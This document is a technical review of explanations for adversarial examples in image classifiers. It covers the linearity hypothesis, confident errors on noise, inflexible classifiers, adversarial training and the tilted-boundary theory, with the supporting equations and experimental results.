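Under the fast gradient sign method with an *ε* of 0.25, this network misclassified 55.4% of the digits. Its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits and 97.6% for the maxout network's mistakes. A softmax over ten classes always gives its top class at least 10%, but this network's confidence can be lower because it computes a separate confidence for each class, and the ten need not add up to 1.

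Goodfellow and his co-authors called RBF networks "naturally immune", in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. That is a weaker property than resisting the attack, since the network still got more than half of the digits wrong. But discarding low-confidence answers would remove most of these errors, which it would not do for the maxout network. The two networks also differ in more than linearity. The RBF network is small and weak, and has little confidence even on clean digits, so its low confidence under attack may partly reflect low confidence in general.

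RBF units also generalise poorly, because an object that moves a few pixels no longer matches the unit's template. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, but every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had high error even on its own training images. They concluded that people had chosen models that are easy to train but also easy to mislead, and that better optimisation methods might eventually remove the trade-off. In 2018, *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* put RBF units at the end of a network of ordinary layers, and *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* used a variant unit called RBFI, chosen "after much experimentation".

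### Confident answers to pure noise

The same reasoning predicts a second kind of mistake. Linear scores become extreme far from the training images, so a classifier that uses them should be confident even about inputs that show nothing. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called such inputs rubbish class examples. They tested their MNIST classifiers on 10,000 inputs, each made of 784 independent values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%.

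| MNIST classifier | Error on noise | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate sigmoid per class | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax classifier | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | none |

A softmax output must divide a total probability of 1 among the ten digits, so it cannot indicate that an input is none of them. With a separate sigmoid for each class, the network could give every digit a low probability, but it still classified two out of three noise samples as digits. A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 made errors on 93.4% of 1,000 noise samples. The RBF network made no errors because the noise lies very far from every template.

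The maxout network's choice of digit for noise was also arbitrary. It labelled 45.3% of its false digits as 5s and none as 8s. To get a chosen class, an attacker could start from noise and take one step along the gradient of that class's probability. On CIFAR-10 this worked in 75.3% of attempts on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. Other researchers had recently produced such "fooling images" with evolutionary algorithms that ran for thousands of generations, which Goodfellow and his co-authors judged to be overkill.

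Hein and colleagues later proved that this behaviour is built into ReLU networks. When almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the network's confidence approaches 100%. The input moves away from the origin in a straight line, and because the network has a finite number of linear regions, all of them convex, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on every logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the highest logit and the rest grows without limit. The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical rows in that region's matrix *V*, and identical rows are hard to imagine in a normally trained network. By contrast, they proved that an RBF network gives each of the *K* classes a probability close to 1/*K* once an input is far enough from all the training points.

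As Hein and colleagues point out, the theorem needs inputs with no limit on their size, but pixel values in real images run only from 0 to 1. The 2014 test drew its noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts about two thirds of values outside that range, so none of the samples was a valid image. The test shows how a network behaves when it extrapolates a long way, rather than how it responds to a small change in a photograph.

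In the 2014 paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also trained a maxout network until it made no errors on the Gaussian noise, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. One gradient sign step from a noise sample was still enough to cause an error. Correcting the network at random points did not remove the directions in which a small step changes its answer, so the 98.35% figure is weaker evidence about adversarial examples than it first appears.

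### Averaging and generative models do not help

Two other explanations were in circulation in 2014, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested both. According to one, adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, which averaging many networks would cancel out. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random starting weights and orderings of the training images, and averaged their outputs. When they attacked the whole ensemble with an *ε* of 0.25, it misread 91.1% of the digits. When they designed the perturbation against just one of the twelve, the ensemble still misread 87.9%, so the other eleven networks gave almost no protection.

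The linearity hypothesis predicts this, since an average of similar linear functions is another linear function with similar weights. Any other account in which the twelve networks learn nearly the same thing would predict it too. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against explanations based on quirks of individual networks, but weaker evidence for linearity.

The other idea was that classifiers misread adversarial examples because they learn only to tell the classes apart. A generative model learns what the data look like, so it might be confident only about real digits. The test used a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), which has 0.88% error on ordinary digits. Many generative models rely on a separate classifier on top, and an attack might fool only that classifier, but the MP-DBM classifies digits with the generative model itself. The attacker can also compute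 its gradients. At an *ε* of 0.25, the MP-DBM misread 97.5% of the attacked digits, more than the maxout network did. Goodfellow and his co-authors said that some other kind of generative training might still help.

### Is linearity the cause in deep networks?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* claims in its introduction that linear behaviour in many dimensions is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples", and makes the stronger claim in its abstract that this behaviour is the "primary cause" of networks' vulnerability. The dot-product argument proves a version of the weaker claim, that any linear score with many weights of reasonable size can shift a long way under changes that are small in every pixel. For logistic regression and softmax classifiers, the experiments show that the shift is large enough to change almost every label.

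Theorists later proved the argument for networks with random, untrained weights. *Feature Averaging* (2024) recounts several studies showing that these networks are approximately linear and that a typical input lies close to their decision boundary. The paper also proves that a network trained on one artificial data distribution is approximately linear and therefore has adversarial examples. None of these results covers a network trained on photographs.

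For trained deep networks, the main evidence for the linearity hypothesis is that the fast gradient sign method works. Its success is impressive because the attack uses only the slope at the starting image, and a network full of fine pockets would have little reason to fail at the end of a long straight step. But the attack does not require linearity, since it succeeds if the loss keeps rising along the chosen direction, even if the rise accelerates or levels off. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, a 2024 survey, notes that researchers have questioned the linear assumption while the attack remains in wide use, and takes this as a sign of its practical validity. But the method's popularity shows only that the gradient is a useful guide.

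Attacks that take several steps can test the linearity hypothesis. If the loss were exactly linear within the allowed range, the first gradient would point to the worst perturbation, and recomputing it after each step would gain nothing. Papernot and colleagues describe later attacks that recompute the gradient over many small steps, returning to the permitted range after each one. Goodfellow reported in 2018 that networks trained to resist the one-step method were fooled by attacks that used more computation. In those networks, at least, the gradient at the starting image was a poor guide to the worst nearby point.

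Some results also fit the stronger claim poorly. In his article for general readers, Goodfellow wrote that his team had found adversarial examples for every model it tested, including nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar training image and computes no weighted sum. In a 2016 lecture he listed "various non-linear units" among failed defences, without giving details. Such units may have remained vulnerable, or they may have failed as the quadratic networks did, because nobody could train them well.

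Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list local linearity as one of several proposed explanations, alongside the tilted boundary.

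## Classifiers too inflexible for the task

The linearity hypothesis attributes adversarial examples to a property that networks have regardless of what they are classifying. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) argued instead that a classifier is vulnerable when it is too inflexible for the difficulty of its task. A type of classifier is more flexible if it can represent a richer family of decision functions. For example, a linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries, while a quadratic one, which also uses products of pairs of pixels, can draw some curved ones.

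### Average distance to the boundary

The analysis covers classifiers with two classes, +1 and −1. Such a classifier computes a score *f*(*x*) for an image *x* and answers with the sign of the score. Fawzi and colleagues defined three properties:

- The risk, *R*, is the probability that the classifier gets a random image wrong.
- The adversarial robustness, *ρ*, is the L2 distance from an image to the decision boundary, averaged over all images.
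- The robustness to random noise is the radius of the largest sphere around an image on which a random point changes the answer with at most some small probability *ε*, again averaged over all images.

Low risk does not imply high robustness, nor does high robustness imply low risk. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, but it is wrong half the time if there are two equally common classes.

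Whether a given *ρ* counts as small depends on how far apart the classes are. Fawzi and colleagues measured this separation as the average distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the other class. They assumed that a perturbation about a tenth of that length would leave the true label unchanged.

They also defended their use of the L2 norm against Goodfellow's case for the max norm. They argued that his comparison of the two on MNIST was unfair because the region within his L2 limit contains the whole region within his max norm limit and is vastly larger. Giving the two regions equal volume would roughly halve the L2 limit. They still thought the max norm probably suited digits better, but constructed an example with pictures of sports balls for which the L2 norm was the better choice.

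### Telling lines apart by direction or by brightness

The paper's running example is a set of square pictures with *d* pixels, each showing a single line one pixel wide. The line is vertical in class +1 and horizontal in class −1. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount *a* in the vertical pictures and darker by *a* in the horizontal ones. A person would classify the pictures by the direction of the line and might never notice the difference in brightness.

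A linear classifier cannot use the direction to tell the classes apart. Without the brightness clue, the vertical pictures add up to a picture whose pixels all equal 1, and so do the horizontal ones. Any weighted sum of the pixels therefore has the same average in each class, so it can't be positive for all of one class and negative for all of the other.

With the clue, adding up the pixels is enough:

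*f*(*x*) = (sum of the pixels) / √*d* − 1

A vertical picture has √*d* line pixels, so its pixels add up to √*d* + *da* and its score is *a*√*d*. A horizontal picture scores −*a*√*d*, so the classifier makes no errors, however small *a* is. But its robustness is only *a*√*d*, because its weight vector has length 1 and the size of the score is therefore the distance to the boundary. An attacker can bring a vertical picture to the boundary by lowering every pixel by *a*, which erases the clue. In a 5 by 5 picture with *a* = 0.02, this perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.1, and the line looks the same.

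A quadratic classifier can use the direction. Take a 2 by 2 picture with *x*₁ above *x*₂ in the left column and *x*₃ above *x*₄ in the right column. Fawzi and colleagues used the score

*f*(*x*) = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ − *x*₁*x*₃ − *x*₂*x*₄

which adds the products of vertical neighbours and subtracts those of horizontal neighbours. It equals (*x*₁ − *x*₄)(*x*₂ − *x*₃), so brightening all the pixels together has no effect. Every vertical picture scores 1 and every horizontal one −1.

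To reach this boundary, an attacker has to move half the brightness of one pixel in the line to the pixel diagonally opposite. This perturbation has length 1/√2, about 0.71, and produces an image halfway between a vertical and a horizontal line, so a person would hesitate too. The best linear classifier has a robustness of only 0.1 on the same pictures when *a* is 0.05. Both classifiers label every picture correctly, so only their robustness shows which one has captured what Fawzi and colleagues called the stronger concept.

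### A limit for every classifier of a given type

The limit for linear classifiers follows from a short calculation. Suppose the classes are equally common and a classifier with score *w*·*x* + *b* makes no errors. The distance from an image to the boundary is the size of the score divided by ‖*w*‖₂. Averaged over class +1, this is (*w*·*m*₊ + *b*)/‖*w*‖₂, where *m*₊ is the mean image of the class. Averaged over class −1, it is −(*w*·*m*₋ + *b*)/‖*w*‖₂. The constant *b* cancels when we average the two, which leaves

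*ρ* = *w*·(*m*₊ − *m*₋) / (2‖*w*‖₂) ≤ ½ ‖*m*₊ − *m*₋‖₂

So the robustness is at most half the distance between the two mean images, however the classifier was trained. It reaches this limit when the weight vector is parallel to the line joining the means, and falls below it when the boundary is not perpendicular to that line. The boundary tilting explanation starts from this fact. In the line example, the means differ by 2*a* in every pixel, so the limit is *a*√*d*. The pixel sum reaches this limit, so no error-free linear classifier is more robust.

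Errors raise the limit by 2*MR* for a classifier without a constant term and by 4*MR* for one with a constant term, where *M* is the length of the longest possible image.

Fawzi and colleagues proved a more general version for any classifier whose score controls the distance to its boundary. The condition is that for some numbers *τ* > 0 and *γ* between 0 and 1,

distance from *x* to the boundary ≤ *τ* |*f*(*x*)|^*γ*

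Under this condition, they showed that

*ρ* ≤ 4^(1−*γ*) *τ* ( *p*₊E₊[*f*] − *p*₋E₋[*f*] + 2 *f*ₘₐₓ *R* )^*γ*

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the shares of the two classes, E₊[*f*] and E₋[*f*] are their average scores, and *f*ₘₐₓ is the largest size that the score can have. The first two terms measure how far apart the classifier puts the classes on average. The last one corrects for misclassified images, whose scores have the wrong sign. For a linear classifier, *τ* is 1/‖*w*‖₂ and *γ* is 1, which gives the limit above.

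Quadratic classifiers have a *γ* of ½. Here the score is a weighted sum of products *xᵢxⱼ*, so the average of each such product takes over the role of the mean image. These averages form a matrix for each class, the second-moment matrix *C*. For equally common classes and no errors, the limit is

*ρ* ≤ 2 √( *K* ‖½*C*₊ − ½*C*₋‖\* )

The norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. *K* caps how strongly the classifier may favour one class. In the 2 by 2 line example, the two mean images get closer as *a* shrinks, but the matrices stay apart because vertical neighbours are bright together in one class and horizontal neighbours in the other. With *K* = 1, the limit is about 2 for small *a*, while the actual value is 0.71.

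Fawzi and colleagues called these differences between the classes, in means or in second moments, the distinguishability of the task for a family of classifiers. They expected the classes' mean images to be close together in many vision tasks, since objects of one class vary so much in position and shape. If so, no accurate linear classifier can be robust. A large limit on robustness allows for a robust classifier but doesn't show that one exists.

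### The gap between noise and attack

The same paper contains a theorem on the gap found in 2013 between random noise and chosen perturbations. It applies to linear classifiers, with *ε* as the fraction of the time that noise may change the answer. For any *ε* below 1/12, the robustness to random noise is between √*d* / √(2 ln(2/*ε*)) and √*d* / √(1 − 12*ε*) times the adversarial robustness. If *ε* is 1%, the ratio lies between 0.31√*d* and 1.07√*d*. For MNIST, where √*d* is 28, noise must be roughly 9 to 30 times as long as the shortest successful attack to change the answer that often.

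The dot-product argument gives the same factor, with aligned pixel changes having √*d* times the effect of random ones. In the line example with *a* = 0.1/√*d*, the adversarial robustness is 0.1 for every picture size. The robustness to noise grows with picture size, and for 50 by 50 pictures it is at least 15 times the adversarial robustness. The classifier therefore looks more reliable under random testing as pictures get larger, although an attack of the same length still works.

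### Experiments on digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues tested these ideas with support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A plain SVM is linear. Others use polynomials or radial basis functions (RBFs), and narrower RBFs allow the boundary to bend more sharply. The team trained SVMs to separate 4s from 5s in MNIST, using 2,000 images, and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, using 1,000. They scaled every image to length 1. The average distance to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs.

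| Classifier | Test error, digits | *ρ*, digits | Test error, photographs | *ρ*, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic SVM | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic SVM | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| RBF SVM, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16% | 0.04 |
| RBF SVM, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The results on digits support the explanation. The cubic SVM is three times as robust as the linear SVM and has a lower error, and the narrow RBF classifier is four times as robust. On the photographs, however, every classifier is fragile, and the quadratic SVM is no more robust than the linear one. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that none of the classifiers had captured the essence of the task. They suggested either more flexible classifiers or better training, since the upper limit on robustness for quadratic classifiers on this task is 0.87, far above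 the 0.03 that the quadratic SVM achieved.

The theoretical limits explain less of the table than they seem to. Half the distance between the means is 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs, not far above the linear SVM's 0.08 and 0.04. But the theorem also has the error term, and the linear SVM got 14.5% of its training photographs wrong. Even the smaller version of that term adds 0.29, which raises the limit for the photographs to 0.35. That is almost the distance between the classes, so the theorem does not show that this classifier had to be fragile. The quadratic limits, 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs, are larger than the distances between the classes, so they don't constrain robustness at all.

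The theorem on noise fits the measurements much better. For a flat boundary and a 1% error rate, it predicts that noise must be about √*d*/2.3 times as long as the attack, which is 12 times for the digits and 24 times for the photographs. The measured ratios for the linear SVM are about 12 and 23. The polynomial SVMs have nearly the same ratios, even though the theorem does not cover them.

A last set of experiments used convolutional networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each network had about 35% error, so that differences in accuracy would not confuse the comparison. A second layer made the network considerably more robust, but a third layer or extra width made little difference. On ImageNet, the much deeper VGG-16 and VGG-19 both failed under perturbations averaging 0.3% of the image's norm.

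### Curved boundaries and partly random noise

The noise theorem holds only for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to curved boundaries and to perturbations that are partly random and partly chosen. In this semi-random setting, the attacker finds the shortest perturbation that changes the label within a randomly chosen *m*-dimensional subspace. With *m* = *d* this is an ordinary attack, and with *m* = 1 it is random noise along a single line.

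For linear classifiers, they proved that the semi-random perturbation is, with high probability, √(*d*/*m*) times as long as the unrestricted one, up to constants that are close to 1 once *m* reaches a few hundred. This is because the direction that leads straight to the boundary keeps about √(*m*/*d*) of its length when projected onto a random *m*-dimensional subspace. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the unrestricted one.

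The result for curved boundaries needs a measure of curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues took the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side, and chose the smaller of the balls from the two sides. The curvature of the boundary is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on it. A flat boundary has zero curvature, since balls of any size fit. The √(*d*/*m*) rule survives, with slightly wider constants, if

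curvature × distance from the image to the boundary ≤ 0.2 *m*/*d*

again leaving out a constant near 1. For *m* = *d*/100, this means that every ball must have a radius at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

They then measured how far real networks depart from the rule, using 1,000 images per network. If the rule held exactly, the measured ratio divided by √(*d*/*m*) would be 1. For *m* = *d*/100, the averages were close to this, at 1.05 for the small network LeNet on MNIST, 1.10 for LeNet on CIFAR-10, and 1.04 for VGG-19 on ImageNet. The spread between images was 0.08 for VGG-19 but 0.34 for LeNet on MNIST.

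In one demonstration, the subspace consisted of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. The smallest perturbation built from them made a network label the altered photograph "pineapple", and the words were invisible in the photograph.

The experiments do not confirm the curvature condition, which is sufficient for the rule but not necessary. Fawzi and colleagues considered the curvature too hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where three classes met. Strictly, the condition fails for any ReLU network whose boundary has a crease, because no ball can touch the crease from inside the fold. The theorem also takes the distance to the boundary as given, so it explains why random testing misses a nearby boundary but not why the boundary is so close. The 2015 paper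 had attributed that closeness to inflexibility.

### What the task adds to the linearity hypothesis

The linearity hypothesis and the 2015 analysis by Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard both trace adversarial examples to limited models and explain why linear classifiers are vulnerable. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard still presented their account as an alternative because it ties vulnerability to the difficulty of the task.

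In the line example, the per-pixel change needed to fool the classifier depends on how faint the clue is, not on the number of pixels. Suppose *a*, the strength of the clue, stays fixed while the number of pixels *d* grows. An attacker who changes every pixel by *δ* shifts the score of the pixel-sum classifier by *δ*√*d*, which grows with the number of pixels, as in the dot-product argument. But the score starts at *a*√*d*, which grows just as fast, so the attacker needs *δ* = *a* at every picture size. By the same logic, a linear classifier can be both accurate and robust on a task where the class means are far apart.

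The two papers also got different results with more flexible models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy could not train quadratic networks that both resisted attack and fitted the data. The quadratic SVM of 2015 fitted all its training digits and was twice as robust as the linear one. However, it only had to separate two digits, and it was still far from immune to attack.

### Deep networks are flexible and still vulnerable

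The obvious objection is that deep networks are very flexible. They are accurate where linear classifiers fail, and with enough units they can approximate any continuous function. Szegedy and colleagues had even linked the strange behaviour of networks to their expressiveness. The 2015 paper gives no limit for deep networks that would answer this objection. Its general condition covers piecewise linear functions, with *γ* = 1, but it gives no value of *τ* for them.

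A defender can reply that robust classification requires more flexibility than accurate classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, illustrated this with a few points that a straight line separates. Under the max norm, the allowed perturbations of each point form a small square around it, and the line cuts through some of the squares. Separating the squares requires a much more complicated boundary.

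To test this, they used adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Their attack was the many-step form of the gradient sign method. On MNIST, with a max norm limit of 0.3, they began with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The small networks could learn the digits in ordinary training, but in adversarial training they gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, they compared a deep residual network with a version ten times as wide. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

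| Network | Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Wide | ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Narrow | adversarial | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | adversarial | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

In the table, the training method mattered far more for robustness than the network's size. Extra width alone hardly helped against the 20-step attack. Combined with adversarial training, it added 7.9 points of accuracy on unaltered images but only 2.1 points under attack. These results support a more modest claim than the conclusion of Mądry and colleagues that capacity, their word for flexibility, is crucial for robustness.

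Consistent with this, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks did better against attacks that follow the gradient but not against the stronger attack of Carlini and Wagner. It suggested that larger networks have smaller gradients, which makes gradient-following attacks less effective without making the networks truly robust.

Adversarial training at a much larger scale still leaves a gap between accuracy on attacked and unaltered images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and 93.68% on unaltered images, after training a very large network on 500 million samples. A smaller network in the same paper, with 79 million parameters, beat the previous record holder, with 267 million, by a point because its size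 was better matched to its amount of training data.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the success rate of attacks falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's parameters, whatever the training method. This is little evidence about whether inflexible classifiers explain adversarial examples in the 2013 sense, because the figure is an average over random perturbations, geometric masks and image corruptions, none of which involves searching for the worst case near an image.

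### Robust networks that training does not find

Even if a family of classifiers is flexible enough to contain a robust one, ordinary training may still produce a fragile one. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved a related result in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*. They constructed classification problems for which accurate and stable ReLU networks exist, but any network with layer sizes fixed in advance is either inaccurate or unstable once there is enough data.

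Their construction resembles the line pictures. The data points lie along a line, ever closer together, with alternating labels, and every second point is shifted slightly off the line. A small network can classify every point correctly by using that offset, as the pixel sum does by using brightness. If an attacker removes the offset, the network has to classify the points by their position along the line. A ReLU network of fixed size can change its predicted label only a limited number of times along a line, so with enough points it misclassifies some of them. A stable network therefore needs more units as the number of data points grows.

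The theorem applies only when the data vastly outnumber what the network can represent. For two hidden layers of 100 units, its condition requires on the order of a million examples, times an unspecified constant, and for ten such layers it requires about 10³⁰. Practical networks are far from meeting this condition, so a lack of units in this sense can't be what makes them fragile.

Other proofs concern the training method. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) analysed gradient flow, an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps, in two-layer ReLU networks. It proved that gradient flow favours fragile networks even where robust ones exist. The proof limits the number of training examples relative to the dimension, but the paper conjectures that this restriction can be relaxed considerably. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proved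 a similar result for clustered data, where the same preference in the training method produces networks that classify new examples well but are fragile.

*Feature Averaging* offers a mechanism in which gradient descent tends to combine many localised features, each fairly robust on its own, into one averaged feature that separates the classes but is easier to disturb. The pixel sum is a crude example, since it adds up every part of the picture instead of detecting any particular line.

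These proofs cover small networks and artificial data. The most direct evidence for trained image classifiers is in the CIFAR-10 table above. The narrow network's accuracy under the 20-step attack was 0.8% after ordinary training and 43.7% after adversarial training, even though its architecture, and so its flexibility, was the same in both cases.

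## A decision boundary tilted close to the data

The CIFAR-10 networks show that the same type of classifier can have a fragile boundary or a sturdier one. In August 2016, Tanay and Griffin proposed a geometric explanation for fragile boundaries. Real images fill only a thin part of input space, called the data submanifold. A boundary can separate the classes well where it crosses the submanifold and still lie close to the submanifold elsewhere.

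Suppose all the images lie along a straight road, with one class to the west and the other to the east. A fence that crosses the road between them separates the classes equally well at a right angle or, at the same spot, on a very shallow slant. Since the test images are all on the road, a classifier gets the same test score with either fence. With the slanted fence, however, a short step off the road takes even an image well inside its own class to the wrong side.

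Real image datasets leave many such directions unconstrained. The corner pixels of an MNIST digit, for example, are almost always black, so a classifier can give them large weights with hardly any effect on its accuracy.

This explanation requires neither pockets nor curved boundaries, so it allows for adversarial examples in linear classifiers. It also fits the 2013 noise experiment, as would any explanation based on a flat boundary near the data. Unlike the linearity hypothesis, it implies that a linear classifier is vulnerable only if its boundary tilts towards the data.

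### Mirror images and the deviation angle

The mathematics covers linear classifiers with two classes, *I* and *J*. Such a classifier gives an image *x* the score *d*(*x*) = *c*·*x* + *c*₀, where the weight vector *c* has length 1, so the score is also the distance to the boundary, with a sign for the side. Tanay and Griffin defined the mirror image of *x* as its reflection in the boundary:

*m*(*x*) = *x* − 2*d*(*x*)*c*

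The mirror image of an image across the decision boundary is the nearest image with exactly the opposite score. "A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) says that a classifier has no adversarial examples if reflecting class *I* across its boundary gives exactly class *J*. An attacker who crosses such a boundary and goes equally far beyond it ends up with a real image of the other class.

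They built a task that meets this condition. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 pictures of each class gave weights near zero to the left half and nearly equal weights to the right half. Reflecting a picture across this classifier's decision boundary swaps black for white, so a person would agree with the new label.

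Real classes rarely fit the strict condition, so Tanay and Griffin also needed a measure of how vulnerable a classifier is. The measure starts from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose mean image is closer. Its boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the two means, *i* and *j*, and crosses that line halfway. It is the only boundary that reflects *i* onto *j*, so no other linear classifier can meet the strict condition. The nearest-centroid classifier may still have adversarial examples, but they treated it as the least vulnerable linear classifier.

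They then defined the adversarial strength of any other boundary as

strength = arctan( ‖*j* − *m*(*i*)‖ / ‖*i* − *m*(*i*)‖ )

The numerator is the distance from the reflected mean to the other class's mean, and the denominator is the distance the mean moved when it was reflected. The strength is zero for the nearest-centroid classifier and approaches a right angle as the boundary gets closer to *i*.

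This formula reduces to a single angle if the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means. Let *δ* be the deviation angle, the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the means, and let *D* be the distance between the means. The distance from *i* to the boundary is ½*D* cos *δ*, so the reflected mean *m*(*i*) is *D* cos *δ* from *i*. The points *i*, *m*(*i*) and *j* form a right triangle with hypotenuse *D*, so the distance from *m*(*i*) to *j* is *D* sin *δ*. The ratio in the formula is therefore tan *δ*, and the strength is *δ*. If the boundary misses the midpoint, adversarial examples are stronger for the class closer to it and weaker for the other.

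Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard give ½*D* as the limit on this distance for an error-free linear classifier. The classifier here has a distance of ½*D* cos *δ*, so it attains a fraction of that limit equal to the cosine of the deviation angle.

If the images of class *I* have standard deviation *σ* along *c*, and the boundary is closer than *σ* to the mean image *i*, a sizeable share of the class falls on the wrong side. An accurate classifier can therefore have strong adversarial examples only if *σ* is tiny, which means that its weight vector must point in a direction in which the data hardly vary.

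### Why tilting costs almost nothing

Let *z* be a direction of very low variance. The weight vector of any linear classifier is then a mixture of *z* and some direction *y* perpendicular to it:

*c* = cos(*θ*) *y* + sin(*θ*) *z*

The angle *θ* is the tilt. In boundary tilting, Tanay and Griffin increase *θ* and adjust the constant term so that the boundary still crosses the data in the same place. The score becomes

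cos(*θ*) (*x*·*y* + *k*) + sin(*θ*) (*x*·*z*)

where *k* stays fixed. If the data have no variance at all along *z*, and we measure from where they lie, *x*·*z* is zero for every image. Tilting then multiplies every score by the same positive number, so no label changes at any tilt short of a right angle. But the scores are distances, and they all shrink in proportion to cos(*θ*).

With a little variance along *z*, a few labels do change. Tanay and Griffin worked out how many for a bell-shaped cloud of points centred on the boundary. If the cloud is round, turning the boundary through an angle *α* sweeps out two opposite wedges and relabels a share *α*/180° of the points. To get a flattened cloud, squash the round one along *z*. This divides the slope of every line by the same factor, and the relabelled share becomes

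(1/*π*) [ arctan(*s* tan *θ*₂) − arctan(*s* tan *θ*₁) ]

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the old and new tilts and *s* is the standard deviation along *z* divided by that along *y*.

In their example, the variance along *z* is a millionth of the variance along *y*, so *s* is 0.001. The tilt goes from 10% to 90% of a right angle, or from 9° to 81°. The tangents of these angles are 0.158 and 6.31, so the turn relabels about (0.0063 − 0.0002)/*π*, or 0.2%, of the points, compared with 40% in a round cloud. The turn also makes the average distance from a point to the boundary about six times smaller. If the tilt increases to 99% of a right angle, about 2% of the points are relabelled and the average distance is about 63 times smaller than at the start.

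If *z* is also perpendicular to the line joining the class means, tilting towards *z* drives the deviation angle towards a right angle. Tanay and Griffin concluded that every linear classifier has a tilted counterpart that labels the data almost identically and has arbitrarily strong adversarial examples. Strictly, the examples can be arbitrarily strong only if the data has no variance in some direction, because otherwise the share of relabelled points eventually grows as the boundary tilts further. The argument shows that such boundaries exist but not why training would choose one, which overfitting is meant to explain.

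### Three types of adversarial example

Tanay and Griffin compared linear classifiers by their error rate and their deviation angle. The nearest-centroid classifier has an angle of zero but usually makes more errors than necessary. The most accurate linear classifier typically has a larger angle, because it uses differences between the classes other than the one between their means. They sorted adversarial examples accordingly:

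- Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself.
- Type 1 affects classifiers with a deviation angle up to that of the most accurate one. The extra vulnerability is the price of fewer errors.
- Type 2 affects classifiers with a larger angle than that. Another linear classifier always does at least as well with weaker adversarial examples, so the vulnerability buys nothing.

They attributed types 0 and 1 to the limited expressiveness of linear classifiers, which agrees with the 2015 analysis. In their theory, type 2 does not depend on this limitation.

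The distinction led Tanay and Griffin to reinterpret the logistic regression model that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had fooled on 3s and 7s. They considered the perturbation meaningful because it looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, which is the weight vector of the nearest-centroid classifier. It is also plainly visible, whereas the fine noise that fooled GoogLeNet on the panda image is invisible. They concluded that fooling a linear classifier on MNIST does little to explain how deep networks fail on photographs.

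### Experiments with regularisation

A linear classifier can also fail in the way that GoogLeNet does, and Tanay and Griffin produced such failures in a support vector machine by changing how they trained it. In a soft-margin machine, a parameter sets the penalty for leaving a training image on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. A low penalty gives strong regularisation, because the machine can keep its weights small without fitting awkward images. In the extreme, every training image counts equally, and the weight vector points from one class mean to the other. A high penalty forces the machine to fit every image.

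They first replaced 5% of the pictures in the black-and-white task with pure noise. Half of these are bound to be misclassified, so no classifier can get below 2.5% error on new pictures. They then trained one machine with regularisation and one without. On MNIST, they trained machines to separate 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation, each ten times weaker than the last.

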